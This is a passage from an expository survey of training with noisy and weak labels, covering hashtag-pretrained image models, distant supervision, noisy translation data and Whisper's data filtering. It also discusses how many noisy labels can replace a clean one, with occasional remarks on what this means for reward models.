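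Sun and colleagues' results don't support their broad conclusion that the scale of the data seems able to overpower label noise in cases such as glasses labeled as tortoises. Fine-tuning on ImageNet discards the layer that assigns JFT's labels and trains a new one on clean labels, so the final score doesn't measure whether the pretrained network called glasses tortoises. The new layer only needs features that distinguish the two, and the network could learn these from a dataset with many wrong labels. A reward model that is trained on faulty preference labels and then used directly doesn't get a new layer trained on clean labels.

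### How the Instagram study worked

JFT-300M still depended on a complicated and secret cleaning process. Mahajan and colleagues wanted to know how well models could learn from hashtags almost as users had written them. They selected hashtags using WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms. A hashtag qualified if WordNet contained it, either as written or with a space inserted, so #brownbear matched "brown bear". Their three vocabularies contained about 1,500 hashtags that match ImageNet's 1,000 classes, about 17,000 that match any noun in WordNet, and the 8,500 most frequent of those 17,000.

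The researchers merged two hashtags only if both matched exactly the same set of meanings, a cautious rule that keeps a word with an extra sense separate from its synonym. They then collected public images with at least one hashtag from the vocabulary. In a set of a billion images with the 17,000-hashtag vocabulary, each image had about two usable hashtags on average.

The network assigned a probability to every hashtag in the vocabulary, and the probabilities added up to 1. For an image with k hashtags, the loss was

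loss = −(1/k) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ)

where p₁ to pₖ are the probabilities of the hashtags the user wrote. For the bear photograph with its three remaining tags, the loss is lowest when each tag gets a probability of one third, and even then it is about 1.1. The photographer didn't write #river, so any probability the network gives to "river" is lost to the three tags that count, and training pushes it down even though the river is in the picture. The researchers also tried a separate yes-or-no prediction for each hashtag, which seems a more natural fit for images with several tags, but the results were significantly worse.

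One network, pretrained to predict hashtags on all 3.5 billion images, reached 84.2 percent accuracy on ImageNet after fine-tuning. The same design trained only on ImageNet reached about 79.6 percent. When the pretrained network was frozen and only a linear classifier was trained on ImageNet, accuracy was 83.6 percent. The features learned from hashtags were good enough that fine-tuning the whole network added just 0.6 points, although the linear classifier was also trained on all of ImageNet's clean labels.

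Mahajan and colleagues set the record of 85.4 percent with 940 million images, the 1,500 hashtags matched to ImageNet, and a network about four times as large. This was not the largest dataset. The previous best was 82.7 percent.

Some of the hashtag network's lead came from disputed test labels. The researchers showed five annotators every answer marked wrong under ImageNet's labels and accepted it if at least four called it correct. With these answers accepted, the hashtag network, pretrained on 3.5 billion images, scored 90.4 percent and the network trained only on ImageNet scored 87.5 percent, so the lead narrowed from 4.6 points to 2.9.

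As with JFT-300M, accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, in this case from 3.5 million to about 1 billion. Between 1 billion and 3.5 billion images, accuracy rose more slowly than this trend, even on versions of ImageNet with thousands more classes, where it had plenty of room to improve.

### The injected-noise test

Mahajan and colleagues could not say exactly how noisy the hashtags were, so they added errors deliberately. They took a billion images with the 17,000-hashtag vocabulary and replaced a fixed share of the hashtags, chosen at random, with others drawn in proportion to their frequency. They pretrained a network on the altered data and then trained only a linear classifier on ImageNet. Replacing 10 percent of the hashtags lowered accuracy by less than 1 point, and replacing 25 percent lowered it by about 2 points.

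These replacements had nothing to do with what the pictures showed. Pictures of a bear and a wolf were about equally likely to be relabeled #fineart, the most popular tag in the vocabulary. The injected errors were therefore random and spread over thousands of wrong classes, which is close to the least harmful case in the theory of label noise. Small losses are also unsurprising on a logarithmic curve, which predicts that discarding a quarter of the images would lose only about an eighth of what a tenfold increase in data gains.

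The test did not measure the effect of systematic errors. To measure it, Mahajan and colleagues would have had to mislabel one recognizable kind of picture the same way every time, for instance by tagging every black wolf as a bear, and then check what the network predicted for black wolves.

The experiment also doesn't measure the harm from errors already in the data. The baseline network was trained on users' original hashtags, some of which were irrelevant or missing, and nobody trained a comparison network on a billion correctly tagged images. Mahajan and colleagues suggested that label noise may be a limited issue for networks trained on billions of images, and their experiment supports this for additional random errors at rates up to 25 percent. They thought their networks were robust because the networks were too small to fit the data fully.

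### What more images did not fix

Several choices about the data mattered more than the injected errors, including how to handle the very unequal frequency of the hashtags. #fineart appeared more than a million times as often as #shirtfront, the rarest tag in the 17,000-hashtag vocabulary, so sampling images in their natural proportions devotes most of the training to a few popular tags. Mahajan and colleagues corrected this by repeating images with rare tags. If a tag's frequency f was below a threshold t, they repeated its images about √(t/f) times, or ten times for a tag 100 times rarer than the threshold. In another version they used t/f, which makes the tags about equally frequent. Either method raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points, more than twice the drop from replacing a quarter of the hashtags. Joulin and colleagues had already called equal sampling essential for learning good features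 from the Flickr captions.

How often a tag appears depends on how people use Instagram, so a larger sample can't correct the imbalance, just as it can't correct systematic errors in the labels. But the researchers could detect the imbalance by counting tags, and they didn't need clean labels to reduce it.

The choice of hashtags also mattered. On the standard ImageNet test, networks trained on the 1,500 matched hashtags outperformed networks trained on twice as many images with a broader vocabulary. On a version of ImageNet with 9,000 classes, however, networks trained with the 17,000-hashtag vocabulary did better by about 7 points. Mahajan and colleagues concluded that choosing labels to suit the final task may be much more fruitful than collecting more images. Across 5,730 hashtags, the network also predicted concrete nouns better than abstract ones. For example, #eiffeltower corresponds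 to a specific sight, while #party can go with almost any scene.

Larger networks made better use of the same data. With 940 million images, a network of about 190 million parameters reached 84.2 percent accuracy, one of 470 million reached 85.1 percent, and one of 830 million reached 85.4 percent. Without hashtag pretraining, larger networks brought no meaningful improvement on ImageNet. Sun and colleagues had seen the same pattern when JFT-300M improved results in locating objects by 1.9 points for a 50-layer network and 3 points for a 152-layer one. A team with a small model may therefore get little from a very large weak dataset. In the Instagram study, hashtag pretraining gave the smallest network little or no improvement in locating objects, and sometimes made its results worse.

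Finally, hashtag pretraining made one task worse. A network pretrained on a billion Instagram images scored 65.3 at finding keypoints, such as the joints of a human body, while one pretrained on ImageNet scored 67.0. Hashtag pretraining helped more with locating whole objects when a rough location was enough. A hashtag names something in a picture but doesn't give its location, and Mahajan and colleagues suspected that learning to predict hashtags improves recognition at the expense of localization. Weak labels don't always have this effect. With a different system, pretraining on JFT-300M raised the score for finding keypoints from 62.4 to 64.8.

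### The 2022 follow-up

Four years later, Singh, Gustafson and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment with newer networks and 3.6 billion Instagram images in *Revisiting Weakly Supervised Pre-Training of Visual Perception Models*. They enlarged the vocabulary to about 27,000 merged hashtags and gave rare ones more weight than before. If an image had a hashtag that occurred on fewer than 5,000 images, they repeated it about 100 times. Such images made up 30 percent of the training data. Their best network reached 88.6 percent on ImageNet after fine-tuning, more than 3 points above the 2018 record.

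A network of the same design pretrained on JFT-300M had also reached 88.6 percent. Singh and colleagues counted JFT as supervised data because Google seemed to have curated and annotated it partly by hand. They inferred that 3.6 billion hashtag images provide about as much training signal as JFT's 300 million. That would make one JFT image worth about twelve hashtag images. They warned that such comparisons are inexact because the training recipes differ in many ways besides the data.

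Singh and colleagues also tested how well networks could classify ImageNet pictures without having seen any of ImageNet's labels, which earlier studies had not done. They used WordNet to translate the networks' hashtag predictions into ImageNet classes, and one network got 65.1 percent right. Some hashtags are far more common than others, but ImageNet's test set has the same number of pictures in every class, so they then adjusted the predictions until all the classes came up about equally often. This raised accuracy to 75.3 percent without using any test labels.

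The same network reached 82.0 percent accuracy after fine-tuning on 1 percent of ImageNet, or about 13 labeled images per class, when its classifier started from the translated hashtags. Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet brought it to 87.9 percent. About 13,000 clean labels therefore added almost 7 points to the accuracy reached by training on 3.6 billion weakly labeled images alone. Part of this gain probably came from learning what ImageNet's class names mean, which the weak labels couldn't provide, rather than from correcting wrong hashtags. On this test, training on the large weak dataset alone gave a worse result than training on ImageNet alone had in 2017, even with a much newer network.

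The hashtags gave the network useful information beyond the images themselves. Singh and colleagues compared their network with one of the same size that other researchers had trained on a billion Instagram pictures without labels. After fine-tuning on 1 percent of ImageNet, the hashtag network reached 79.2 percent accuracy and the other reached 57.5 percent. With all the ImageNet labels, the figures were 87.9 and 83.8 percent. The hashtag network was also trained on more images, so the hashtags may not explain the whole difference.

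Unlike the earlier studies, this one looked for patterns that the network might have picked up from the way people use hashtags. The network predicted #football and #basketball more often for photographs of men, and #makeup and #bikini more often for photographs of women. In some experiments it also seemed to associate photographs of Black people with #mugshot and #prison. The cause was unclear, because the researchers found that their test dataset of faces contained many actual mug shots, disproportionately of Black people. They published the network without its last layer, which predicts hashtags. Other teams could still use the network's features, since they would have replaced that layer anyway.

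### What has replaced hashtags

By 2025, few leading image models learned mainly from hashtags. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) describe a progression from Joulin and colleagues' Flickr captions, through the Instagram studies, to models that learn to match images with whole captions. They write that weak labels reached their full potential only with this last method. Unlike a list of hashtags, a caption can describe how the things in a picture relate to each other.

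Siméoni and colleagues pretrained their model, DINOv3, without labels. It is self-supervised, meaning it learns from images alone, partly by learning to produce similar outputs for different crops of the same picture. The images came mostly from Instagram, the source of Mahajan and colleagues' hashtags, but the researchers ignored the text. With a linear classifier on top, DINOv3 came within 1 point of the best caption-trained models on ImageNet. It was far better at outlining objects, scoring 55.9 on a standard test against 42.7 and 38.9 for two leading caption-trained models. Hashtags had clearly beaten self-supervision in the 2022 comparison, but that result was out of date within three years.

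Volume alone wasn't enough for this method either. Siméoni and colleagues started from about 17 billion Instagram images, automatically selected a smaller, more balanced set, and then added some public datasets. In a shortened training run, a model trained on this mixture reached 87.2 percent on ImageNet, compared with 84.8 percent for one trained on the raw images. On a test of plant and animal species, the scores were 87.0 and 70.1 percent.

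*Efficient Universal Perception Encoder* (2026) describes caption-trained models as strong at understanding what an image shows but often disappointing at tasks that need a prediction for every part of it, and self-supervised models as having the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) compares four ways to pretrain the image-processing part of a larger model. Three use captions, one uses only images, and none uses hashtag prediction.

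*Xray-Visual Models* (Mishra, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta, Facebook's parent company, that still uses hashtags in pretraining. The network first learns to fill in hidden parts of images and videos, then to predict hashtags, and finally to match images and videos with text. In one comparison, accuracy on ImageNet was 87.1 percent after the hashtag stage and 87.3 percent after the third. The frequency problem that Mahajan and colleagues met in 2018 also remained. Balancing common and rare concepts in the caption data raised a smaller model's ImageNet accuracy from 65.4 to 72.7 percent.

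Mishra and colleagues also replaced what users had written about their videos with captions generated by an AI model. This made it easier to find a video from a description, but accuracy at recognizing human actions fell by 4 percent. They attributed the drop to losing the hashtags, which often name the action in a video when a generated caption doesn't. When they trained on both kinds of text with equal weight, they recovered the lost accuracy and kept the improvement in search.

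## Weak labels in language and speech

Language researchers had a large supply of free labels well before the first experiments with Flickr captions. In 2001, two Microsoft researchers who wanted a better grammar checker decided to try training existing algorithms on far more text before designing a new one.

### Free labels that were nearly clean

In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation*, Banko and Brill (2001) studied the choice between words that people often confuse, such as "then" and "than" or "principal" and "principle". A program can make a training example without human annotation by hiding the confusable word in a sentence and using that word as the label. The label is almost certainly correct if the text is well edited, because the writer has nearly always chosen the right word.

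Banko and Brill collected a billion words of news, literature, scientific abstracts and government transcripts, about a thousand times more than anyone had used for the task of choosing between confusable words. They then trained four simple learning methods on increasingly large portions of this text. Average accuracy over ten sets of confusable words rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of text, and it was still rising at a billion words. They concluded that the field should reconsider how it divided its money between algorithms and data.

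This result is evidence that more data helps, but not that more data overcomes noise, because these labels contained hardly any. A second experiment in the same paper used noisy labels, and the extra data eventually stopped helping. Banko and Brill trained ten classifiers on different samples of one million correctly labeled words, used them to label the rest of the corpus, and added only the examples to which all ten gave the same label. The table shows the percent accuracy of the resulting classifiers on two pairs of words.

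| Training data | then / than | among / between |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million words, correct labels | 96.2 | 81.8 |
| The same, plus machine labels from 10 million words | 96.2 | 83.4 |
| The same, plus machine labels from 100 million words | 97.2 | 82.7 |
| The same, plus machine labels from 500 million words | 95.9 | 82.5 |
| 500 million words, all machine labels kept | 76.0 | 53.2 |
| 1 billion words, correct labels | 98.8 | 90.2 |

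In Banko and Brill's experiments, adding machine-labeled examples improved accuracy at first, but adding more lowered it. Without the agreement filter, accuracy fell much further, and the classifier chose correctly between "among" and "between" barely more than half the time. Banko and Brill attributed the decline to bias in which examples the classifiers selected. The ten classifiers had also learned from the same million words, so they probably shared many mistakes, and a larger batch of their labels would repeat those mistakes more often.

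A very large corpus can give unreliable estimates even when its text is correct. Curran and Osborne (2002), in *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates*, tested whether a billion words are enough to estimate how often single words occur. Many of the estimates stabilized, but those for some words never did.

In 2009, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira made the broader case for volume in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*. Their example was a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006, taken from unfiltered web pages and full of sentence fragments, misspellings and grammatical mistakes. It was a million times larger than the Brown Corpus, a standard collection with hand-corrected annotations, and they judged that its size outweighed its faults. This is plausible for misspellings, since people usually spell a word correctly and their errors vary.

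Machine translation and speech recognition were the biggest successes in machine learning for language, although they are much harder than tasks such as sorting documents by topic. Halevy and colleagues attributed this to the data. People translate documents and caption broadcasts every day for their own purposes, which produces many inputs paired with the desired outputs. Hardly anyone marks the parts of speech in a sentence unless a researcher pays for it. On this account, weak labels work best when people already do the task and need the result to be right. Even for translation and speech, though, the web data contained errors that researchers had to remove.

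### Labels from a database of facts

Relation extraction turns sentences into facts, such as who founded a company or which country a city is in. The standard hand-labeled collection had about 17,000 examples. *Distant supervision for relation extraction without labeled data* (Mintz, Bills and colleagues, 2009) instead took its labels from Freebase, a public database. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences that named two people, places or organizations. If Freebase listed a relation between the two, the sentence became a training example for that relation. From 800,000 articles and 1.8 million facts about 102 relations, the program produced a very large training set without anyone reading the sentences.

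Freebase listed Richmond as a place in Virginia and Nantes as a place in France. The phrase "Richmond, the capital of Virginia" is a good training example, so a classifier that learns from it can infer from "Vienna, the capital of Austria" that Vienna is in Austria. But the program gives the same label to "Henry's Edict of Nantes helped the Protestants of France", which isn't about where Nantes is.

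Mintz and colleagues relied on the volume of data to outweigh such errors. The wording of the Nantes sentence is so unusual that it will rarely match another sentence. They also combined the evidence from all sentences about the same pair. A sentence that mentions "Steven Spielberg's film Saving Private Ryan" leaves open whether he directed, wrote or produced it. Another may state that he directed *Saving Private Ryan* without establishing that it is a film. Together they are much stronger evidence that he was the film's director.

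The system extracted 10,000 facts that were not in its training data, and an estimated 67.6 percent of them were correct. That share varied widely between relations. In samples from the 1,000 most confident predictions for each relation, human judges accepted 91 percent of the birthplaces but only 46 percent of the film directors. Directors often write or produce their own films, so sentences about those roles could easily end up with the label "director".

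### One sentence with the wrong label

*Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text* (Riedel, Yao and McCallum, 2010) gives an example of an error that repeats. Freebase recorded that Roger McNamee founded the investment firm Elevation Partners, and a *New York Times* article described him as "a managing director at Elevation Partners". Because the sentence names both McNamee and the firm, the program wrongly labels it as a statement that he founded the firm.

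The classifier then learns that the phrase "a managing director at" is evidence of founding a company, so it may label a managing director who joined an old company last year as a founder. Founders often hold senior posts in their companies, and "managing director" is a stock phrase, unlike the unusual wording of the sentence about the Edict of Nantes. A larger newspaper archive would therefore contain more sentences of this kind with the same wrong label.

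Riedel and colleagues checked samples of sentences by hand for three relations. In the *New York Times*, 38 percent of the sentences labeled with a person's nationality didn't express it, compared with 35 percent for birthplaces and 20 percent for places that contain other places. In Wikipedia, the figures were 20, 20 and 10 percent. The same labeling rule was about twice as noisy on newspaper text as on Wikipedia. Wikipedia articles set out facts about their subjects, and much of Freebase came from Wikipedia. A newspaper often mentions a person and a country together because of some event, without stating the person's citizenship.

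They weakened the rule to assume that at least one sentence naming a related pair states the relation, rather than every such sentence. Their model has a hidden yes-or-no variable for whether each sentence states the fact. Training favors any setting with at least one "yes" for a pair that Freebase lists as related, and penalizes every "yes" for an unrelated pair. A sentence in another article states that McNamee founded Elevation Partners, so the model can mark that sentence "yes" and the one about the managing director "no".

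Among the 1,000 most confident predictions, precision rose from 87 to 91 percent. For the "founded" relation alone, precision among the top 100 rose from 45 to 72 percent. The labeling rule had worked badly for this relation, but this wasn't visible in the overall figure. Riedel and colleagues also tested the more elaborate model with the old assumption, and it did worse than the simple classifier in the human evaluation, so the improvement came from a better assumption about the labels.

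The repair can't help when a pair appears in only one sentence, because that sentence then has to count as a statement of the fact, even if it only calls someone a director. More text helps only if some of it states the fact.

### Emoticons as sentiment labels

Researchers found another free label, for whether a message is positive or negative, in the messages themselves. In 2009, Go, Bhayani and Huang, at Stanford, collected tweets and labeled those with ":)" as positive and those with ":(" as negative. They left out tweets that contained both, and labeled a smaller number by hand for testing. A classifier trained on the emoticon labels learns which words tend to accompany each emoticon, so it can classify a tweet that has none. Other researchers used hashtags in the same way, with #epicfail as a negative label and #thingsilove as a positive one.

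Boia, Faltings and colleagues asked Twitter users to judge tweets and found a weakness in using emoticons as labels. An emoticon's sentiment agreed substantially with that of the whole tweet, but matched that of the accompanying text only slightly more often than chance. Someone who writes "my train is late again :)" may well be in a good mood, but the words alone read as a complaint. The emoticon is then a correct label for the whole tweet but a misleading one for the words, which are what the classifier learns from.

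If these mismatches were random, Twitter could supply enough messages to make up for them. But if people regularly add a smiley to soften a certain kind of complaint, the classifier will learn to treat such complaints as positive. Boia and colleagues concluded that training on the text around emoticons was unlikely to give the best results.

### Which errors damage translation

A translation system learns from sentences paired with their translations. Web pages in several languages provide many such pairs, but the programs that collect them make mistakes. Khayrallah and Koehn (2018), in *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, examined 200 uncleaned German–English pairs from ParaCrawl, a large web collection. Only 23 percent were acceptable. In 41 percent the two sentences were not translations of each other, in another 23 percent at least one was in the wrong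 language, and in 4 percent the two were identical.

To measure the effect of each kind of error separately, they started with a clean collection of about 83 million words and word fragments per language and added data containing one kind of artificial error at a time. They kept all the clean data, and the added data ranged from 5 to 100 percent of its size. They scored the systems with BLEU, which rates from 0 to 100 how closely a translation's words and short phrases match those of a human translation. Trained on clean data alone, a neural network scored 27.2 and an older statistical system scored 24.0. The table shows by how many points each addition raised or lowered these scores.

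| Added data | Neural, 5% added | Neural, 100% added | Statistical, 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences paired at random | −0.7 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| German words in random order | −0.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| English words in random order | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French in place of German | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| French in place of English | −0.5 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| English sentence copied to the German side | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
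| German sentence copied to the English side | −9.6 | −24.0 | −2.9 |
| Uncleaned ParaCrawl data | +0.2 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

Adding as many randomly paired sentences as there were good ones lowered the neural system's score by less than 2 points. Adding 5 percent of untranslated German lowered it by more than a third, and adding 100 percent made the system useless. The noise rate alone would not predict this difference, because the dataset with 5 percent German did far more harm with a twentieth as many wrong pairs.

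Random pairing is an almost ideal case of errors that cancel. Each German sentence gets an English sentence about something else, and no rule connects the two, so the network has little to learn from the mistakes. The copied sentences all follow the same rule of repeating the input, which is far easier to learn than translation. When copies equal to 20 percent of the clean data were added, 60 percent of the neural system's outputs were exact copies of the German, a far higher rate than in its training data.

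This happens partly because a translation system writes one word at a time but searches for the most probable complete sentence. Suppose it gives copying a 5 percent chance at the first word. Once it has written a German word, almost all its training data favors further copying, so each further word might get a probability of 99 percent. A 20-word copy then has a probability of about 4 percent. A correct translation can be worded in many ways. If the best choice at each word has a probability of 80 percent, the most likely 20-word translation has a probability of only about 1 percent. The search therefore returns the copy, even though the system gives 95 percent of the total probability to translations.

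Khayrallah and Koehn suggested that the network was overfitting the copied part of the data. Its score on a development set rose and then fell during training. They also cited Ott and colleagues, who found that copies appeared too often in the output even when they made up less than 2 percent of the training data, and that a wider search made the problem worse. Searching for the highest-scoring output can therefore make an error common even if it is rare in the training data. This matters for reward models too, because developers use them to search for high-scoring responses.

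The same mistake was nearly harmless in the other direction. When the researchers copied English sentences to the German side, the error was in the input and the label was a proper English sentence. The network still learned to produce good English, and its score fell by at most half a point.

When the output side of the training data had equal amounts of French and English, only 6.7 percent of the network's translations came out in French. Khayrallah and Koehn attributed this to the source of the French data, a collection of European Union publications that differed from the news articles in the test. A systematic error in one kind of text did limited damage to translations of another kind. The test did not measure how the network translated German sentences from similar publications, where one would expect much more French.

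Uncleaned ParaCrawl data helped the statistical system but severely damaged the neural one, lowering its score by 9.9 points. In about 4 percent of the ParaCrawl pairs, the two sentences were identical, and adding 5 percent of copied German had caused a similar loss of 9.6 points. The similarity may be partly a coincidence, because ParaCrawl contained many other errors. Statistical systems of that period chose translations mainly from large tables of phrases, where a copied German phrase was probably one rare entry among several more common translations. The harm from an error therefore also depends on the model, and the neural system, though newer and generally better, was more vulnerable here.

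### Transcripts for 680,000 hours of speech

Speech recognition used small clean datasets for a long time, typically about 1,000 hours of audio in academic work. Combining seven existing datasets gave 5,140 hours. In 2022, OpenAI trained its Whisper system on 680,000 hours of audio found on the internet with transcripts. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which describes how Whisper was built, cites the 2018 Instagram study as a precedent for trading quality for quantity.

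Whisper's advantage was largest on tests that differed from the usual training data. On LibriSpeech, a standard collection of recorded audiobooks, it got 2.7 percent of words wrong, the same as a system fine-tuned on LibriSpeech. On other collections, which included phone calls, meetings and dinner conversations, Whisper made 55 percent fewer errors on average than that system, without any training on those collections. Unlike most of the image networks, Whisper got these results without a final round of training on clean labels from the test's own dataset.

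More data helped, but with diminishing returns. The table shows results for medium-sized models trained on subsets of the dataset. Lower word error rates and higher BLEU scores are better.

| Hours of audio | English, % of words wrong | Other languages, % of words wrong | Translation into English, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 | 92.4 | 0.2 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 | 56.6 | 7.9 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 | 36.4 | 19.2 |
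| 681,070 | 9.9 | 29.2 | 24.8 |

The last increase in training data, by a factor of 12.5, lowered the English error rate by only 1 percentage point. Radford and colleagues could not tell whether the models were too small and too briefly trained to benefit from all the data, or whether speech recognition was nearing the point where more data helps little. English performance was also close to that of professional transcribers, which left less room to improve.

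### Why Whisper's developers removed machine-made transcripts

Many transcripts on the internet come from older speech recognition programs. Radford and colleagues wrote several rules to detect these transcripts and removed them from the training data. Older programs often leave out whatever is hard to hear, such as commas, question marks, paragraph breaks and capital letters. A transcript entirely in capitals, or one without a single comma, is therefore unlikely to have been written by a person.

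OpenAI removed machine-made transcripts from Whisper's training data because earlier research on translation had found that mixing human and machine-made data can significantly harm a system. It wanted to keep Whisper from learning "transcript-ese", the style of machine transcripts. People who transcribe talks may miss a word here and there, but they miss different ones. A program that can't write question marks leaves them out of every transcript, and if it mishears a certain name, it will tend to mishear it each time. Millions of people wrote the human transcripts, but a handful of programs may have produced a large share of the others. Cheap preference labels from a single AI model also risk repeating the same errors throughout a dataset.

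The team also used a program to check that the spoken language matched the language of the transcript, and it removed near-duplicate transcripts. After training a first model, it had people inspect the sources on which that model made the most errors, giving priority to the largest. They found transcripts that were incomplete or misaligned with the audio, and machine-made captions that the rules had missed. The researchers explained that variety in the audio makes a model more robust, but that variety in transcript quality has no similar benefit.

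Two repeated errors still got through. In one, early versions of Whisper tended to add a plausible but almost always wrong name for the person speaking. Many human transcripts include speakers' names, but the model received only 30 seconds of audio at a time, which rarely reveals who is talking. The model therefore learned to guess, even though the names in the transcripts were correct. A short round of fine-tuning on transcripts without names fixed this.

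The language check caused the other error. If the audio was in a foreign language and the transcript was in English, the team kept the pair as an example of translation. The program that identified languages mistook a large amount of English speech for Welsh, so English recordings with ordinary English captions entered the dataset as translations from Welsh. Whisper's training data included 9,000 hours labeled as Welsh translation, more than it had for French, Spanish or Russian. Yet the model scored only 13 BLEU when translating Welsh, far below what would be expected from that much data. Processing more audio with the same program would have added more mislabeled English.

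*Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025), a review of the field, concludes from Whisper that large, diverse data can be a powerful substitute for carefully curated datasets. This is right about hand-checked transcripts, but it understates how much automatic and manual filtering Whisper's 680,000 hours of data went through. Others have since applied the approach to single languages, as in *Advancing Arabic Speech Recognition Through Large-Scale Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025).

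### What the projects filtered and what they left to volume

Every project that used noisy labels removed or corrected some of the errors and trusted the amount of data to outweigh the rest.

| Project | Filtered or corrected | Left to volume |
|---|---|---|
| Banko and Brill, machine labels | Examples on which the ten classifiers disagreed | Mistakes that all ten shared |
| Mintz and colleagues | Little beyond rare relations and unusable database entries | Sentences that name a pair without stating the fact |
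| Riedel and colleagues | Such sentences, if another one states the fact | Pairs named in only one sentence |
| Go, Bhayani and Huang | Tweets with both emoticons | Emoticons that contradict the text |
| Radford and colleagues | Machine-made transcripts, mismatched languages, duplicates, poor sources, speakers' names | Imperfect human transcripts |

Most of these filters worked without the correct answer. A program can reject a transcript for its missing commas without a record of what the speaker actually said, and it can discard a German sentence that appears unchanged on the English side without translating it. These filters need little enough computation to run on a whole dataset. They fail when a wrong label looks like a right one. The sentence about McNamee is ordinary newspaper prose, and nothing in its form shows that the label is wrong. Even checking for copied sentences is harder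 than it seems, because Khayrallah and Koehn found many nearly identical pairs that might still be useful, such as lists of names and numbers.

Someone also has to notice an error before they can filter it out. Radford and colleagues found the mislabeled Welsh when they compared the amount of training data for each language with its score on Fleurs, a test set with the same sentences in 102 languages. Welsh was an outlier, so they checked the recordings. Without reliable translations to test against, the 9,000 hours would have looked like a strength of the dataset.

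## How many noisy examples replace one clean example

Whisper's developers had enough audio to discard whole sources of bad transcripts. A team with less data needs to know how many unchecked examples replace one clean example. Researchers can measure this exchange rate by training one model on a clean set and others on increasingly large noisy sets until one matches the model trained on clean data. Krause and colleagues estimated a rate of two web images per clean bird photograph. Singh and colleagues' comparison implies about twelve hashtag images per JFT image. The rate depends on the type of error, the model size, the test and the amount of computing.

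### Diluting clean labels with random ones

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept every clean example in a training set and added a fixed number of randomly labeled examples for each one. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they added up to 100 per clean example. At that ratio, 11 of every 101 labels were correct, because a random label names the right digit one time in ten. A small network still recognized 91 percent of the test digits.

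For each of three datasets, the table shows the noisiest mixture tested and the best network's accuracy. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs.

| Dataset | Random labels per clean label | Correct labels | Share of labels for each wrong class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 10 classes | 100 | 10.9% | 9.9% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10, 10 classes | 10 | 18.2% | 9.1% | 85% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 5 | 16.8% | 0.08% | 70% |

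The ImageNet score is more lenient than the others because it counts an answer as right if the true class is among the network's five best guesses. The noise was also milder than it sounds, because the correct label was still about 200 times as common as any particular wrong one. With preference pairs, 100 random labels per clean one would leave only 50.5 percent of the labels correct. By the 1/(1 − 2r)² rule, a developer would need about 10,000 times as many labels from this mix as clean ones.

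Rolnick and colleagues also measured how much more data a network needs as label noise increases. To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, a network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50. With the random labels included, the training sets had about 22,000 and 510,000 examples. Replacing one label from the less noisy set therefore took about 23 from the noisier set, although the share of correct labels fell only from 18 to 12 percent.

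The theory of random errors predicts nearly the same number. Adding α random labels per clean label divides the average signal by 1 + α, so the total number of labels needed should grow in proportion to (1 + α)². Going from 10 to 50 random labels per clean label multiplies that total by (51/11)², or about 21. Once a network had enough clean labels for the noise level, more data improved its accuracy very little.

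### Why the random labels cancelled

At each training step, a network averages the adjustments from a batch of examples. Rolnick and colleagues suggested that the adjustments from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel within a batch, while those from correct labels point in a consistent direction. In line with this, networks trained with batches of 256 examples tolerated more noise than networks trained with batches of 32. When the researchers simulated an infinitely large batch by replacing the random labels with their average effect on the loss, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. By the same reasoning, a larger batch wouldn't remove systematic errors, because their adjustments also point in a consistent direction.

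The researchers also tried less uniform noise on MNIST. Using 20 noisy labels per clean one, they made one wrong digit increasingly common, until it appeared as often as the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the two digits were almost equally common. It made little difference whether the errors favored digits that networks easily confuse, digits they rarely confuse, or digits chosen at random.

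This is encouraging for datasets in which the correct label is the most common one for every kind of input. But the noise in this test depended only on the digit, not on the particular image, so it couldn't reproduce errors like annotators mistaking black wolves for bears.

In a further test, irrelevant images did less harm than mislabeled relevant ones. Rolnick and colleagues added randomly labeled images from a similar dataset to CIFAR-10, and accuracy dropped only about half as much as it did with mislabeled images from CIFAR-10 itself. With images of pure static, accuracy didn't drop.

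### Dilution is not replacement

Suppose a team has 11,000 correctly labeled digits and adds ten randomly labeled digits for each. At that ratio, the network needs 2,000 clean labels to reach 90 percent accuracy, and the team has far more. If the team instead replaces 10,000 of its 11,000 labels with random ones, the ratio is the same, but only 1,000 clean labels remain and the network falls short of 90 percent.

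Most earlier studies of label noise had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, as did the injected-noise test on Instagram hashtags. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct examples does more damage than adding wrong ones, and that clean labels always gave better results than the same number of noisy ones. The robustness claimed in their title therefore applies when a dataset grows as it gets noisier. A team that collects forum votes may be in this position, since the votes come with new posts and replies, but a team that buys cheaper labels for a fixed set of responses is replacing clean labels with noisy ones.

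### Raw captions against cleaned captions

Random labels added in experiments are simpler than the errors in web data. A more realistic comparison uses alt text, the description a web page supplies for readers who can't see an image. Conceptual Captions is a heavily cleaned dataset of about 3 million images with alt text. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2021) skipped most of this cleaning in *Scaling Up Visual and Vision-Language Representation Learning With Noisy Text Supervision* and collected 1.8 billion image-text pairs.

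They kept a few simple filters. For example, they dropped any text, such as "1920x1080", that appeared with more than ten images, and any text shorter than three words or longer than twenty. Many poor descriptions remained, including file names and one that began "thumbnail for version as of".

Their system, ALIGN, has one network that turns an image into a list of numbers and another that does the same for text. Training makes the two lists similar for a matching image and text, and dissimilar for mismatched pairs in the same batch. OpenAI's CLIP, also from 2021, works the same way.

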